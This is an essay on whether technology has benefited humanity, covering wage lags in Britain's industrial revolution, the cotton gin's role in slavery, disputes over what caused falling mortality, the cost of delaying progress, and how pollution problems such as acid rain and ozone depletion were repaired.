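The lag in Britain's industrial revolution was much shorter, and the evidence for it is better. In 1845 Friedrich Engels described factory owners growing rich while their workers stayed poor. Allen (2009) named the period after him in *Engels' pause*, and reported that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840 while real wages (adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12%. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

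Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, corrects the first pair of figures. The rise in output per worker should have been 39%, and newer data give almost the same result. The 12% came from a wage series by the economic historian Charles Feinstein, whereas the cost-of-living index that Allen actually used gives 18%. Other historians are more optimistic about wages:

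| Wage series | Rise in real wages, 1780–1840 |
|---|---|
| Feinstein | 12% |
| Allen | 18% |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Clark | 46.5% |

Gregory Clark's result depends largely on a new price index. In *Pessimism preserved*, Allen combined what he considered the best parts of Clark's and Feinstein's indices, and the combined index was much closer to Feinstein's. Allen adds that even Clark's series shows a pause, though a milder one.

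Most wage series start from a day's pay, but nobody knows how many days people worked. *Unreal wages?*, by Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf, instead uses the pay of workers hired by the year. This is a better measure of income, but people probably worked more each year as industry grew, so some of the extra income came from extra work. Someone who earned 35% more by working 20% more hours would have earned only about 12% more per hour.

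In Allen's series, real wages rose less than 9% between 1780 and 1830. A labourer who started work at ten in 1780 and stopped at 55 would have seen wages rise about 7% over his or her working life. A child who started in 1805 would have worked for about 25 years before wages began to rise quickly. The 60-year lag covered one full working life and about a third of another. The most optimistic series shows hardly any lag.

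If technology produced all of the growth in wages, these figures also imply that the loss from delaying it would have started small and grown. A ten-year delay beginning in 1820 would have cost British workers about 2% of their real wages in 1830 and about 15% in 1850.

### Why wages lagged, and who gained

Allen explains the pause with a model of the whole economy:

1. New machines made investment more profitable, but Britain had too few mills, houses and roads to make full use of them. Employers could not easily substitute workers for this missing capital.
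2. Owners of capital therefore took most of the extra income. Profits rose from about 20% of national income in the late eighteenth century to over 40% in the middle of the nineteenth.
3. Owners saved about a fifth of their profits and landlords about a seventh of their rents, while workers on average saved nothing. Investment as a share of national income was therefore about 0.196 times the share of profits plus 0.138 times the share of rents, and it grew as profits did.
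4. By about 1850 Britain had built enough capital, and wages began to rise with output.

If this is right, workers' low wages helped fund the growth that later made their grandchildren richer. Allen doubts that wages could have kept up with output, because higher wages would have left owners less to save.

Crafts disagrees about who took the gains. He measures wages against the prices of what Britain produced, rather than the prices of what workers bought, and finds that labour's share of national income barely changed between 1770 and 1860. Profits rose from 17% to 31% of national income, but mainly at the expense of landlords, whose share fell from 22% to 8.5%. Workers' buying power still fell behind, because the prices of goods such as cotton cloth fell much faster than those of food and housing. Britain exported a lot of that cloth, so some of the gains went to customers abroad.

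Rapid population growth was also partly responsible for the pause. In Allen's model, it disappears if the population stays constant. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, attribute the pause to population growth pushing wages down. Crafts estimates that in earlier centuries, population growth as fast as that of 1770–1820 would have cut real wages by about a quarter. Real wages instead rose by about 12% during that period. Workers may therefore have been better off during the pause than they would have been without industry.

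Handloom weavers were among the people who clearly lost, though they did very well at first because spinning machines gave them plenty of cheap yarn. Their weekly pay rose from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 in 1805, then fell back to 75 by 1830 as power looms spread. Many had joined the trade during the boom. There were about 37,000 weavers in 1780, 240,000 in 1820 and 43,000 in 1850. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson have since based a general theory of who gains from machines partly on this period.

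Wages also don't measure living conditions in the new towns. The historians Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney estimated that life expectancy in Britain's large provincial cities fell from about 35 years in the 1820s to 29 in the 1830s, when the national figure was about 40. A cholera epidemic in 1832 explains part of the drop, but life expectancy in these cities was still only about 30 in the 1840s.

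Army records suggest that men born around 1850 were shorter than those born in the 1820s, and some historians date the decline from the eighteenth century. This evidence is less secure because, as Howard Bodenhorn, Timothy Guinnane and Thomas Mroz have pointed out, the army relied on volunteers. If taller, healthier men found better jobs as the economy grew, the average recruit would have become shorter even if the average man had not.

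### The cotton gin and slavery

Many of Britain's mills spun cotton that enslaved people grew in the American South. The type of cotton that grew well inland had sticky seeds, and an enslaved worker needed about ten hours to remove them from one pound of fibre. In 1793 Eli Whitney invented the cotton gin, which let two people clean about fifty pounds in the same time, according to DPLA's *Cotton Gin and the Expansion of Slavery*.

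The cotton gin increased planters' demand for slaves, even though it made cleaning cotton about 25 times as productive. Once cleaning was cheap, planters could sell far more cotton, and they wanted more people to grow it because planting and picking still had to be done by hand. UNCG Libraries' *The Cotton Kingdom and Cotton Production in the Deep South (1820-1860)* reports that American output rose from 3,135 bales in 1790 to more than 3.8 million in 1860, when cotton made up over half of the country's exports.

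The number of enslaved people in the United States rose from fewer than 700,000 in 1790 to nearly 1.5 million by 1820. The price of a slave still roughly doubled between 1795 and 1805, according to Macmillan's *Technology, Cotton, and Slaves*, so demand was growing faster than the enslaved population. By 1850 there were 3.2 million enslaved people, 1.8 million of whom produced cotton, according to Lumen Learning's *The Cotton Revolution*. The 1860 census counted almost 4 million. Macmillan's *Forced Slave Migration to the Lower South, 1790–1860* describes how planters moved or sold more than a million people from the Upper South to the Lower South during those years, breaking up many families.

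Historians disagree about how much of this to blame on the gin. The number of enslaved people had already grown by about half between 1770 and 1790, mostly through births, so slavery was not dying out by itself, although Northern states were abolishing it at the time. This contradicts the traditional account, which UNCG Libraries repeats, that slavery was dying as the tobacco trade declined and the gin revived it. The historian Angela Lakwete also showed in *Inventing the Cotton Gin* (2003) that Southerners had used older kinds of gin before Whitney's.

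The cotton boom had several causes besides the gin. FSCJ's *The Creation Of The Cotton Kingdom* mentions a fast-growing new variety of cotton, steam power, and cheap land that the government had taken from Native Americans. British spinning machines created much of the demand. Slavery lasted until the 1880s in Cuba and Brazil, where sugar and coffee mattered far more than cotton, so it could survive without the gin.

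The cotton gin probably did more to make slavery profitable and move it west than to increase the number of enslaved people, which was growing quickly anyway. Higher profits gave slaveholders more reason to resist abolition. By 1880, fifteen years after abolition, the South was growing more cotton than it had before the Civil War, so the world could still have had cheap cotton if American law had prohibited slavery.

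*The Disaster of Innovation* notes that the cotton gin benefited ordinary people in many countries by helping to make cotton clothes cheap. Early farmers and mill workers at least had descendants who benefited from the changes they lived through, whereas the gin's benefits went mostly to strangers during the lifetimes of the people enslaved.

### Can later gains make up for earlier losses?

One way to judge a technology is to add up its effects on everyone who has ever lived. Suppose generation g has N_g people and the technology changes their well-being by b_g on average, where a negative b_g is a loss. The total effect is Σ N_g b_g. A stricter test requires b_g to be at least zero in every generation.

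The two tests can give different results because later generations are so much larger. If ten generations of 10 million people each lose one unit of welfare per person, and then 8 billion people gain a tenth of a unit each, the net gain is 700 million units, even though ten of the eleven generations lost. The Population Reference Bureau, an American research organisation, estimates that about 117 billion people have ever been born, about 108 billion of them since 8000 BC. Farming therefore does very well on the first test if most of those lives were worth living, but it probably fails the second.

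Adding up everyone's welfare also requires a view about whether it is good to create more people. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit showed that a simple sum can rank an enormous population with lives barely worth living above a smaller one with excellent lives, which he called the "repugnant conclusion". The reply to Diamond that billions of people owe their existence to farming runs into this problem, because it leaves open how good their lives have to be.

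Parfit also noticed that large social changes affect which people are born. After a few generations of farming, hardly anyone alive would have existed if their ancestors had kept hunting. A hungry farmer could not truthfully say that farming had made him worse off, since he would never have been born without it. That makes "mistake" a strange word for the adoption of farming, but it doesn't excuse the cotton boom. Many of the people whom planters sold away from their families were already alive when the boom began, and they lost a great deal.

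Economists often approve of a change if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Within one country, a government can collect money from the winners and pay the losers, but it can't compensate a weaver who died in 1835. John Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that adding up welfare treats separate people as if they were one person, who might sensibly accept pain now for pleasure later. The later gains went to the mill workers' grandchildren rather than to the workers themselves.

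The generation test avoids some of this, but it would reject a technology that slightly harmed one generation and greatly helped every later one. It also relies on averages, which can hide terrible harm to some people within a generation. The average person in 1850 may well have gained from cheap cotton, so the cotton gin would pass, even though it helped slavery expand. A fair test has to consider separate groups as well as separate generations.

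Buterin's claim that technology has been "massively good for humanity" is easiest to defend as a claim about technology's total effect on humanity. It is also fairly safe as a claim about most people born since 1950, when sustained progress against poverty began in much of Asia. It is much harder to defend as a claim that every generation benefited, or that everyone within a generation did.

Both tests leave out animals. According to UN figures, farmers now slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, about ten for every person. Most are chickens that spend their short lives crowded into sheds. If their suffering counts for even a small fraction of ours, it could offset much of the benefit of modern farming, or even outweigh it.

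## How much of the improvement technology caused

Adding up the gains and losses from farming or the cotton gin requires knowing what each of them caused, which is hard even for a single machine. It is much harder to know how much technology contributed to the rise in life expectancy, because incomes, schooling and public spending grew over the same two centuries, and any of them could have lengthened lives.

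### The Preston curve

In 1975 the demographer Samuel Preston found a way to separate the effect of income on life expectancy from the effect of everything else. He plotted countries' life expectancy against their income per person for the 1900s, the 1930s and the 1960s. Each set of points forms a curve that rises steeply among poor countries and flattens among rich ones. A country that gets richer moves along this curve. But the whole curve also shifted upwards, so people in the 1960s lived longer than people in equally rich countries had in the 1930s.

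Let f₀(y) be life expectancy at income y on the old curve and f₁(y) the same on the new one. If a country's income goes from y₀ to y₁, its total gain splits into two parts:

f₁(y₁) − f₀(y₀) = [f₀(y₁) − f₀(y₀)] + [f₁(y₁) − f₀(y₁)]

The first bracket is the movement along the old curve, and the second is the shift to the new one. Suppose life expectancy on the old curve was 40 years at an income of $1,000 and 45 at $2,000, and on the new curve it was 57 at $2,000. A country whose income doubled from $1,000 as the curve shifted would have gained 17 years, 5 from income and 12 from the shift. Preston made this kind of calculation for the world and concluded that income growth explained only 10–25% of the gain in life expectancy between the 1930s and the 1960s. He assigned the other 75–90% to the shift, which he attributed largely to medical progress.

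Technology's share of the improvement could be higher or lower than the 75–90%. It could be higher because technology also made countries richer, which caused some of the movement along the curve. It could be lower because the shift includes everything that improved health at a given income, such as better schooling. Lutz and Kebede (2018), in *Education and Health*, describe a later study in which Preston added literacy and food supply to the comparison. Countries where literacy was ten percentage points higher had a life expectancy about two years higher. On that estimate, the rise in world literacy of about 46 points since 1960 would correspond to about nine extra years of life. Some of those years are probably due to other advantages that literate countries have.

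Habits can shift the curve too. *The rising income gradient in life expectancy in Sweden over six decades* (2025) finds that, within Sweden, the curve shifted most among people with high incomes, especially men. It mentions both medical technology and healthier lifestyles as possible reasons. Because Sweden offers public health care to everyone, new treatments alone would not easily explain why people with high incomes gained most.

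Cutler, Deaton and Lleras-Muney (2006) reviewed the evidence in *The Determinants of Mortality* and tentatively named scientific and technical progress as the ultimate cause of better health. They added that income helps produce this progress and education helps people use it. This is a reasonable reading of the Preston curve, but it leaves open which technologies mattered and how much they could have improved health on their own.

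### McKeown's case for food

The physician Thomas McKeown thought that doctors had taken far too much credit for longer lives. Between the 1950s and the 1970s he studied English death records and reached his conclusion by ruling out the alternatives:

1. The population grew from the late eighteenth century mainly because fewer people died of infectious diseases.
2. Doctors had few effective treatments for these diseases until long after deaths had begun to fall.
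3. Clean water and sewers could prevent diseases such as cholera, but most of the decline came from diseases that spread through the air, above all tuberculosis.
4. It was biologically implausible that so many microbes had become less deadly.
5. The best remaining explanation was that people had more to eat and could resist infection better.

Tuberculosis was Thomas McKeown's best example. In *The Role of Medicine* (1976), he estimated that streptomycin, the first effective drug against the disease, had roughly halved tuberculosis deaths since 1948. But deaths had already fallen so far by 1948 that the drug accounted for only about 3% of the decline since the mid-nineteenth century.

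Other historians found serious errors in the argument. *The McKeown thesis* (Colgrove, 2002) describes how E. A. Wrigley and Roger Schofield used parish registers going back to 1538 to show that England's population grew mainly because births increased, which undermines the argument's first step. In 1988, Simon Szreter re-examined McKeown's data and found that McKeown had confused tuberculosis with bronchitis and pneumonia, and so had misdated the decline of tuberculosis and underestimated the role of clean water and milk. Arguing by elimination was also risky, because any mistake about the alternatives made the case for food look stronger than it was.

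Colgrove reports that most historians still accept the thesis's claim that curative medicine did little to lower death rates before the middle of the twentieth century. They have not agreed on an explanation to replace the rest of the thesis, largely because so many possible causes changed at the same time.

Even if McKeown was right about food, technology would still deserve part of the credit, because farm machinery, railways and steamships made food cheaper. He was arguing against the importance of doctors, who had nothing to do with most of the history of technology.

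### Szreter's case for local government

Szreter's explanation, in *The Importance of Social Intervention in Britain's Mortality Decline c. 1850-1914*, emphasises preventive work by local authorities. Urban life expectancy fell in the 1830s, which suggests that growth alone had made the towns less healthy. Industrial wealth could do little for residents' health until someone paid for pipes, drains and inspectors.

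Victorian engineers knew how to build sewers long before most towns had good ones, and the delay was largely political. *Infant mortality and social causality* (Nosrati, Kelly and Szreter, 2024) recounts that the Public Health Act of 1848 allowed elected councils to tax property owners for water and sewers, but the Treasury discouraged expensive schemes. Parliament did not require every district to have a medical officer until 1875.

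Babies benefited particularly late. In 1911, 152 of every 1,000 babies born to unskilled labourers died in their first year, compared with 77 in middle- and upper-class families. Poverty explains much of this gap, but miners, who were among the best-paid workers, also lost unusually many babies. Arthur Newsholme, the medical officer for Brighton, at first blamed ignorance and distributed hygiene leaflets to thousands of homes. He gradually came to think that advice was not enough for families who lived in crowded rooms near uncollected waste and had nowhere clean to keep milk. Brighton started weekly rubbish collections in 1892. By 1895 Newsholme was calling for a depot to sell sterilised milk, and in 1899 Brighton began collecting rubbish twice a week.

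All of this required knowledge of what made babies ill, rather than a brilliant new invention. Newsholme's generation had that knowledge, and earlier reformers mostly lacked it.

### Clean water in American cities

American cities offer a better test, because they began to clean their water in different years. If deaths fell in each city soon after it installed filters, and did not fall at the same time in cities without them, the filters are the likely cause.

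Cutler and Miller (2005), in *The Role of Public Health Improvements in Health Advances*, used this approach for 13 large cities between 1900 and 1936. After allowing for each city's existing trend and changes in its population, they concluded that filters and chlorine accounted for nearly half of the fall in deaths and three quarters of the fall in infant deaths, at a cost of about $500 per year of life saved. If these figures were right, cheap water treatment would explain a large part of one of the fastest health improvements in history.

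The first correction fixed an arithmetic mistake. Cutler and Miller's statistical model gave clean water's effect on infant mortality as −0.46, in logarithms. They divided 0.46 by the overall fall of 62% to get a share of 74%. As they explain in an *Erratum*, they should have converted the logarithm to a percentage first. Since e^(−0.46) is about 0.63, clean water lowered infant mortality by 37%, which is 59% of the overall fall. Clean water's share of the fall in all deaths changed only from 43% to 41%.

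Anderson, Charles and Rees (2022) raised a more damaging challenge in *Reexamining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts*. They studied 25 cities from 1900 to 1940 and included sewage treatment and clean-milk rules as well as water. They found that water filters reduced infant mortality by 11–12%, and that none of the other measures had a clear effect on the decline. In Cutler and Miller's cities, a reduction of that size would account for less than a fifth of the fall in infant deaths.

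In *Public Health Efforts and the US Mortality Transition*, a summary for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Anderson and colleagues explain why the results differ so much. Cutler and Miller had copied some infant death figures incorrectly, and fixing these errors cut the estimated effect of filters on infant mortality by two thirds. Using the Census Bureau's population estimates throughout halved the estimated effect on total mortality.

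In a comment published under the same title, Cutler and Miller (2022) admitted the copying errors and accepted that filters had done less for infants than they had first thought. But they still attributed 38% of the fall in total mortality to filtration. Anderson and colleagues replied that the remaining dispute is mainly about how many people lived in each city. The United States holds a census only every ten years, so researchers must estimate the population in between. If they overestimate a city's population by 5% after it installs filters, its death rate will look about 5% too low, and they will wrongly attribute the difference to the filters.

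Both teams agree that water filtration helped, and it clearly reduced typhoid. Its effect on infant deaths was probably much smaller than the famous early estimate. Filtration could account for anywhere from about a fifth to nearly two fifths of the decline in all deaths, depending on which team's population figures are better.

The smaller estimates also leave a large decline without a good explanation. Deaths from tuberculosis in the United States fell from 194 per 100,000 people in 1900 to 71 in 1930, before any effective drug existed. Hundreds of local associations campaigned against the disease, but Anderson and colleagues found that the campaign contributed little. State sanatoriums, for instance, reduced deaths by just under 4%. Food and income may therefore have mattered, as McKeown suggested. The data begin in 1900, so they provide little evidence about the effects of the sewers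 and reservoirs that cities had built before then.

City averages can also hide effects on particular groups. Chlorinating the water had no visible effect on deaths among white infants but lowered deaths among Black infants by 9%. One possible reason is that many Black families could not afford to boil or disinfect their water at home. For families who could, chlorination may have mostly saved them the trouble.

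### What vaccines achieved

Vaccines provide much the clearest evidence that a technology lengthened lives, because we know how they work and which diseases they prevent. In 1974 the WHO launched a programme to vaccinate all the world's children. Shattock, Johnson and colleagues (2024), in *Contribution of vaccination to improved survival and health*, estimated what it had achieved in 50 years:

1. They collected figures on how many people in 194 countries had received vaccines against 14 diseases.
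2. They combined 22 models to estimate deaths with these vaccines and deaths in an imagined world with no vaccination after 1974. For measles and polio, the models simulate how infections spread, so they also count unvaccinated people who avoided infection because others were immune.
3. Where models did not cover a country or period, they filled the gap from similar countries and from the number of people vaccinated.
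4. They compared the infant deaths that vaccines had prevented with the total number prevented since 1974 by the fall in infant mortality from all causes.

Vaccines prevented an estimated 154 million deaths, including 146 million among children under five. Measles vaccine alone prevented 93.7 million. Vaccination accounted for 40% of the worldwide fall in infant mortality. Its share ranged from 21% in the WHO's Western Pacific region to 52% in Africa.

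These numbers come from models, and Shattock and colleagues say their ranges should not be read as margins of error for the final results. The WHO paid for the study and employs several of its authors. Without a measles vaccine, governments might have tried harder to isolate or treat sick children, which would have prevented some of the extra deaths. But the estimate also omits smallpox eradication, Covid vaccines and several other vaccines, so it could easily be too low. An earlier study, *Estimating the health impact of vaccination against ten pathogens* (2021), similarly found that vaccines prevented 37 million deaths in 98 poorer countries between 2000 and 2019, with a likely range of 30 to 48 million.

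Even with vaccines, the invention was only part of the cause. A combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough had existed since the 1940s, but fewer than 5% of the world's children received all three doses in 1974, compared with 86% in 2019. Most of that increase came from money, refrigerators, health workers and political effort, and relatively little from better vaccines.

### Shares that add up to more than 100%

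Suppose a vaccination campaign needs both a vaccine and a clinic, and it saves 100 children. If either were missing, all 100 would die. By the counterfactual test, the vaccine and the clinic each caused the whole improvement, so their shares add up to 200%.

The opposite can happen when two things can replace each other. If a family can either drink chlorinated water or boil its own, taking away either one alone may harm nobody, so each appears to have caused nothing.

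Most of the causes in this debate interact in one of these ways. Researchers can estimate what would happen without vaccines or without schools, but they therefore cannot divide the rise in life expectancy into shares for technology, income and government that add up to the total. A claim that technology "caused half" of the improvement makes sense only with a description of what the world would have been like without it, including what people would have done instead.

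### Knowledge or power

Historians and economists also disagree about what drives progress more broadly. Joel Mokyr, an economic historian who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, believes it is mainly useful knowledge. In *The Gifts of Athena* (2002), he divides this into knowledge of how nature works and knowledge of how to do things. For most of history, people found techniques that worked without understanding why, so they could not improve them much. Once scientists and craftsmen began to exchange ideas freely in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, each kind of knowledge helped the other grow.

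The history of vaccines fits this well. Edward Jenner showed in 1796 that cowpox protected people from smallpox, but he didn't know why, and almost 90 years passed before Louis Pasteur used a rabies vaccine on a human patient. After scientists established that germs cause disease, new vaccines followed much faster. Mokyr argues that the same discovery saved many lives before there were drugs to treat infections, because it persuaded households to wash their hands, protect their food and boil milk. These habits might explain some of the decline in American mortality that sewage works and milk rules do not.

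*The Progress Paradox* (Prewitt, 2025) revives economist Kenneth Arrow's argument that firms in competitive markets fund too little research because rivals can copy the results. Prewitt thinks technology has advanced with help from governments and from firms hoping for monopolies. If he is right, free markets and technological progress go together less naturally than Andreessen suggests.

Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, argue in *Power and Progress* (2023) that new machines raise wages only if they make employers want more workers, usually by creating new kinds of work, and if workers have enough bargaining power to claim part of the gains. In medieval England, better farming and windmills produced a surplus that went largely to lords and the Church. In Britain after about 1850, railways created many new jobs, while trade unions, factory laws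 and a wider right to vote gave workers more bargaining power. Andreessen, by contrast, treats higher productivity as the main driver of wages and expects it to benefit the entire population.

Allen can explain the end of Britain's long wage pause through investment rather than unions, so that evidence does not settle the question. The history of public health supports Acemoglu and Johnson somewhat better. Towns spent much more on water and sewers from the 1870s, soon after Parliament gave many working men in towns the vote, although by then councils could also borrow more cheaply and knew more about disease.

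Mokyr mostly explains where new abilities come from, while Acemoglu and Johnson mostly explain who gets to use them. They disagree about whether the benefits would have spread widely without organised pressure. Vaccines would probably have spread much more slowly without it, though that pressure came more from international agencies and donors than from workers.

Buterin agrees partly with each side. Like Mokyr, he treats invention as the main source of improvement and worries about institutions that obstruct it. But he also accepts Acemoglu and Johnson's point that people can choose a technology's direction, since he credits deliberate effort for cleaner air and cheap solar power. He expects that effort to come from public debate that influences scientists, companies, donors and governments. Acemoglu and Johnson would put more weight on conflict, because people who profit from a harmful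 or unequal technology often won't give it up just because they lost an argument.

### Why delay is a separate question

Even if technology caused the whole rise in life expectancy since 1900, a ten-year delay now would not necessarily do great harm. The total value of technology is the difference between today's world and one without any of it. The marginal value is what we gain from having a little more of it, or getting it a little sooner. For example, people would die within days without water, but most of them would gain almost nothing from an extra litre.

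A technology's share of a long-run improvement can badly understate the value of getting it early. McKeown estimated that streptomycin contributed only about 3% of the long decline in tuberculosis. But it roughly halved the deaths that remained, so for a patient in 1950, a few years' delay could easily have been fatal.

We can roughly estimate how many more people would have died if the vaccination programme had been delayed. Suppose it had started in 1984 instead of 1974 and followed the same path ten years late. By 2024 it would have achieved what the real programme had achieved by 2014, so the world would have missed the last ten years of benefits. The programme prevented about 3.1 million deaths a year on average, so the delay would have led to roughly 31 million more deaths.

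The measles vaccine went through a real delay of similar length. The United States licensed it in 1963, but the worldwide programme began 11 years later. Measles vaccination prevented an average of 1.9 million deaths a year after 1974, so 11 more years at that rate would have prevented about 20 million. That is an upper estimate, because poor countries would have needed years to build up their programmes whenever they started. The delay came mainly from most poor countries lacking the money and health services to use the vaccine. Regulators had already approved it, and opponents of technology had little to do with the wait. Faster delivery would therefore have helped these countries' children much more than faster invention.

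### The cost of being ten years behind

Buterin's claim covers technology in general. To estimate what a ten-year setback would cost, we can ask how many more people would die this year if everyone faced the death rates of ten years ago:

1. Count the people alive today at each age.
2. Multiply each number by the death rate for that age ten years ago.
3. Add up the results and subtract the deaths that actually occur.

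The extra deaths are Σ N(x)[m₁₀(x) − m₀(x)], where N(x) is the number of people aged x, m₀(x) is today's death rate at that age and m₁₀(x) is the rate ten years ago.

The calculation has to go age by age. The risk of dying has fallen at most ages, but the overall death rate has stayed at around 7.5 per 1,000 people for the past decade because there are now more old people.

A result from the demographer Nathan Keyfitz gives a good approximation without a full table of death rates. He showed that if death rates at every age change by the same small percentage, life expectancy changes by H times that percentage in the opposite direction. Here H = −∫S(a) ln S(a) da / ∫S(a) da, and S(a) is again the share of people who survive to age a. For a population with a life expectancy in the low seventies, H is about 0.2. It is well below 1 because most deaths now happen in old age, when someone who escapes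 one cause of death will often die of another within a few years.

World life expectancy was about 1.7 years lower ten years ago, or 2.3%. Dividing 2.3% by 0.2 gives death rates about 12% higher than today's. About 61 million people died in 2023, so another 12% would be roughly 7 million deaths. The true figure could differ by a million or two, partly because death rates did not fall equally at all ages. The next step is to assume how much of the improvement technology caused:

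| Share of the improvement due to technology | Extra deaths in one year | Loss of life expectancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 7 million | 20 months |
| Half | 3.5 million | 10 months |
| A quarter | 1.8 million | 5 months |

Even the figure in the bottom row is more than seven times the number of deaths Uppsala recorded from organised violence in 2025. Buterin is therefore right that a general delay would be very harmful, even if technology caused only a modest share of the improvement.

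But the table describes a world that has lost ten years of progress of every kind, including the spread of old inventions. Much of the recent improvement in poor countries came from vaccines, mosquito nets and HIV drugs that already existed ten years ago. If research paused while clinics kept distributing these, the harm would be much smaller at first, but it would grow as patients missed treatments that researchers would otherwise have discovered.

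Multiplying the extra deaths by the number of years a delay lasts would also overstate the total. A person who dies at 80 this year won't be alive to die at 82, so later years would have fewer deaths than the table suggests. Lost years of life are a better measure for long delays. Neither measure includes pain, disability, lost income or lost convenience, all of which would make delay look worse.

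The calculation also ignores the harm that a delay could prevent. Even a one in 1,000 yearly risk of a nuclear war that kills a billion people has an expected death toll more than half that in the bottom row. If slowing weapons technology removed most of that risk, it could offset a good part of the harm from lost progress, whereas slowing vaccines would not reduce the risk at all.

Delay has sometimes prevented harm in medicine too. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US drug regulator, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without better evidence that it was safe. She held it back for more than a year, until doctors elsewhere discovered that it caused severe birth defects. The drug harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide, but very few in the United States. Her delay did Americans little harm, because it applied to one drug and they already had other sedatives.

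## Environmental damage and whether later technology repairs it

Frances Kelsey could keep thalidomide off the American market because drugs needed a regulator's approval. Coal fires and refrigerator gases needed no such approval, so people discovered the damage after it had spread and then had to repair it.

Buterin thinks later technology can usually repair the environmental damage done by earlier technology if people make a deliberate effort. He calls climate change a major exception to a century in which nearly everything improved, and cites estimates that it could cause about 100 million extra deaths by 2100. But he is hopeful because solar power has become cheap and because people have solved earlier environmental problems. His examples are London's smog, acid rain, ozone depletion, air pollution in Chinese cities and forest loss.

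Andreessen sees regulators only as obstacles, so it matters in each case whether a better invention replaced the harmful one because it was cheaper or only because governments forced the change.

### London's smoke

The diarist John Evelyn published a pamphlet against London's coal smoke in 1661, but the air did not reach its worst until the late nineteenth century. In December 1952, cold, still weather trapped the smoke over the city for five days. The Greater London Authority puts the toll at about 4,000 extra deaths that month. Researchers who later counted deaths up to the following February estimated about 12,000.

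Parliament passed the Clean Air Act within four years of the 1952 smog, which *Earth 2020*, a collection of essays on the environment, calls a swift response. But according to The Victorian Web, that smog came at the end of a long series, and the Act came 295 years after Evelyn's pamphlet.

Britain's Clean Air Act of 1956 allowed councils to declare smoke control areas and gave households grants to convert their fireplaces. Gas fires, electric heaters and smokeless fuel already existed, but many people kept burning coal because it was cheap and they liked an open fire. Smoke had been falling for decades before the Act as gas and electricity spread, and North Sea gas later replaced much of the remaining coal. Law and technology both contributed, but the law mostly sped up a change that had already begun.

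London's air is far cleaner now but still harmful. Researchers at Imperial College London attributed roughly 4,000 deaths in 2019 to air pollution, mostly from invisible particles and gases.

### Acid rain

Burning coal releases sulphur dioxide, which forms sulphuric acid in the air and falls in rain, often in another country. Works in Progress' *The end of acid rain* recounts that Robert Angus Smith, a chemist who studied Manchester's air, named the problem acid rain in 1872. Researchers did not begin to measure it rigorously until 1963, at Hubbard Brook, a forest in New Hampshire. European governments agreed to cut emissions in 1985, and the United States passed its main law on acid rain in 1990.

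The technology for washing sulphur out of smoke had been ready for decades. Battersea power station in London was using it in the 1930s, but few other power stations did the same. Washing the smoke cost the owners money, while most of the benefit went to people, lakes and forests downwind. Economists call this an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people who took no part in the decision. Many power stations instead built taller chimneys, which cleaned up the local air by sending the acid further away.

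The American law capped total emissions and let companies trade permits, which gave those that could cut most cheaply a reason to cut more. In the first few years, about half of the reduction came from scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, and about half from low-sulphur coal. American power stations now emit over 90% less sulphur dioxide than in 1990. This was mostly due to the law, because hardly anyone would have paid for a scrubber without it.

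The National's *Feeling world weary* (2023) reports that some plant and animal communities will take longer to recover, and that acid rain still affects parts of China and India. In 2025 India exempted more than three quarters of its coal-fired power stations from a rule requiring scrubbers, so environmental recovery can stall even when the equipment is available.

### The ozone layer

Chemists developed CFCs in the late 1920s as a safer replacement for refrigerator gases that could poison people or catch fire. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that protects people from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, and governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987, only 13 years after the first warning.

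DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, mostly stopped looking for substitutes around 1980, when new rules seemed unlikely, and resumed in 1986, when rules seemed likely again. The substitutes were new technology, but the prospect of regulation gave companies a reason to develop them.

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations weather agency, reports in *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* that every country has ratified the Montreal Protocol and that ozone-destroying chemicals over Antarctica have fallen about a third of the way back to their earlier level. The WMO expects the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that the treaty will prevent 2.3 million skin cancer deaths among Americans born between 1890 and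 2100.

The ozone hole can still be large in some years. CIRES's *NOAA, NASA rank 2026 ozone hole among 10 largest on record* (2026) reports that the latest hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years because of an unusually strong ring of winds around the South Pole. It would have been even larger without the treaty. A more lasting concern is that factories use some ozone-destroying chemicals as ingredients for other products, and some of these leak. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes research suggesting that these leaks, together with space debris, could delay recovery by up to a decade.

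Many of the substitutes spare the ozone layer but trap a great deal of heat, so in 2016 governments agreed to phase those down too, the third fix to refrigeration in a century. The WMO expects this phase-down to avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

### The air in Chinese cities

Buterin remembers heavy smog on his visits to China in 2014, and says that by 2020 the air often seemed as clean as in many Western cities. He cites an estimate that the smog cut life expectancy by over five years. The best-known estimate of that size, 5.5 years, comes from a 2013 study of the Huai River. The government had provided free coal for winter heating north of the river. A larger 2017 study by mostly the same team lowered the estimate to about three years.

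The American embassy in Beijing began publishing hourly pollution readings in 2008. China adopted a national clean-air plan in 2013 and declared a "war on pollution" the next year. *Drivers of improved PM2.5 air quality in China* (Zhang et al., 2019) credits most of the improvement by 2017 to stricter limits for power stations and factories, better boilers, the closure of outdated plants and a switch away from household coal. These measures relied on equipment that other countries had used for years, so the government's main contribution was to make people install it.

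New technology also helped by making pollution data harder to falsify. Local officials had an incentive to report clean air, but from 2012 automatic monitors sent their readings straight to Beijing. Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2022) found that reported levels of coarse particles immediately rose by about 35%, presumably because officials had been hiding some of the pollution.

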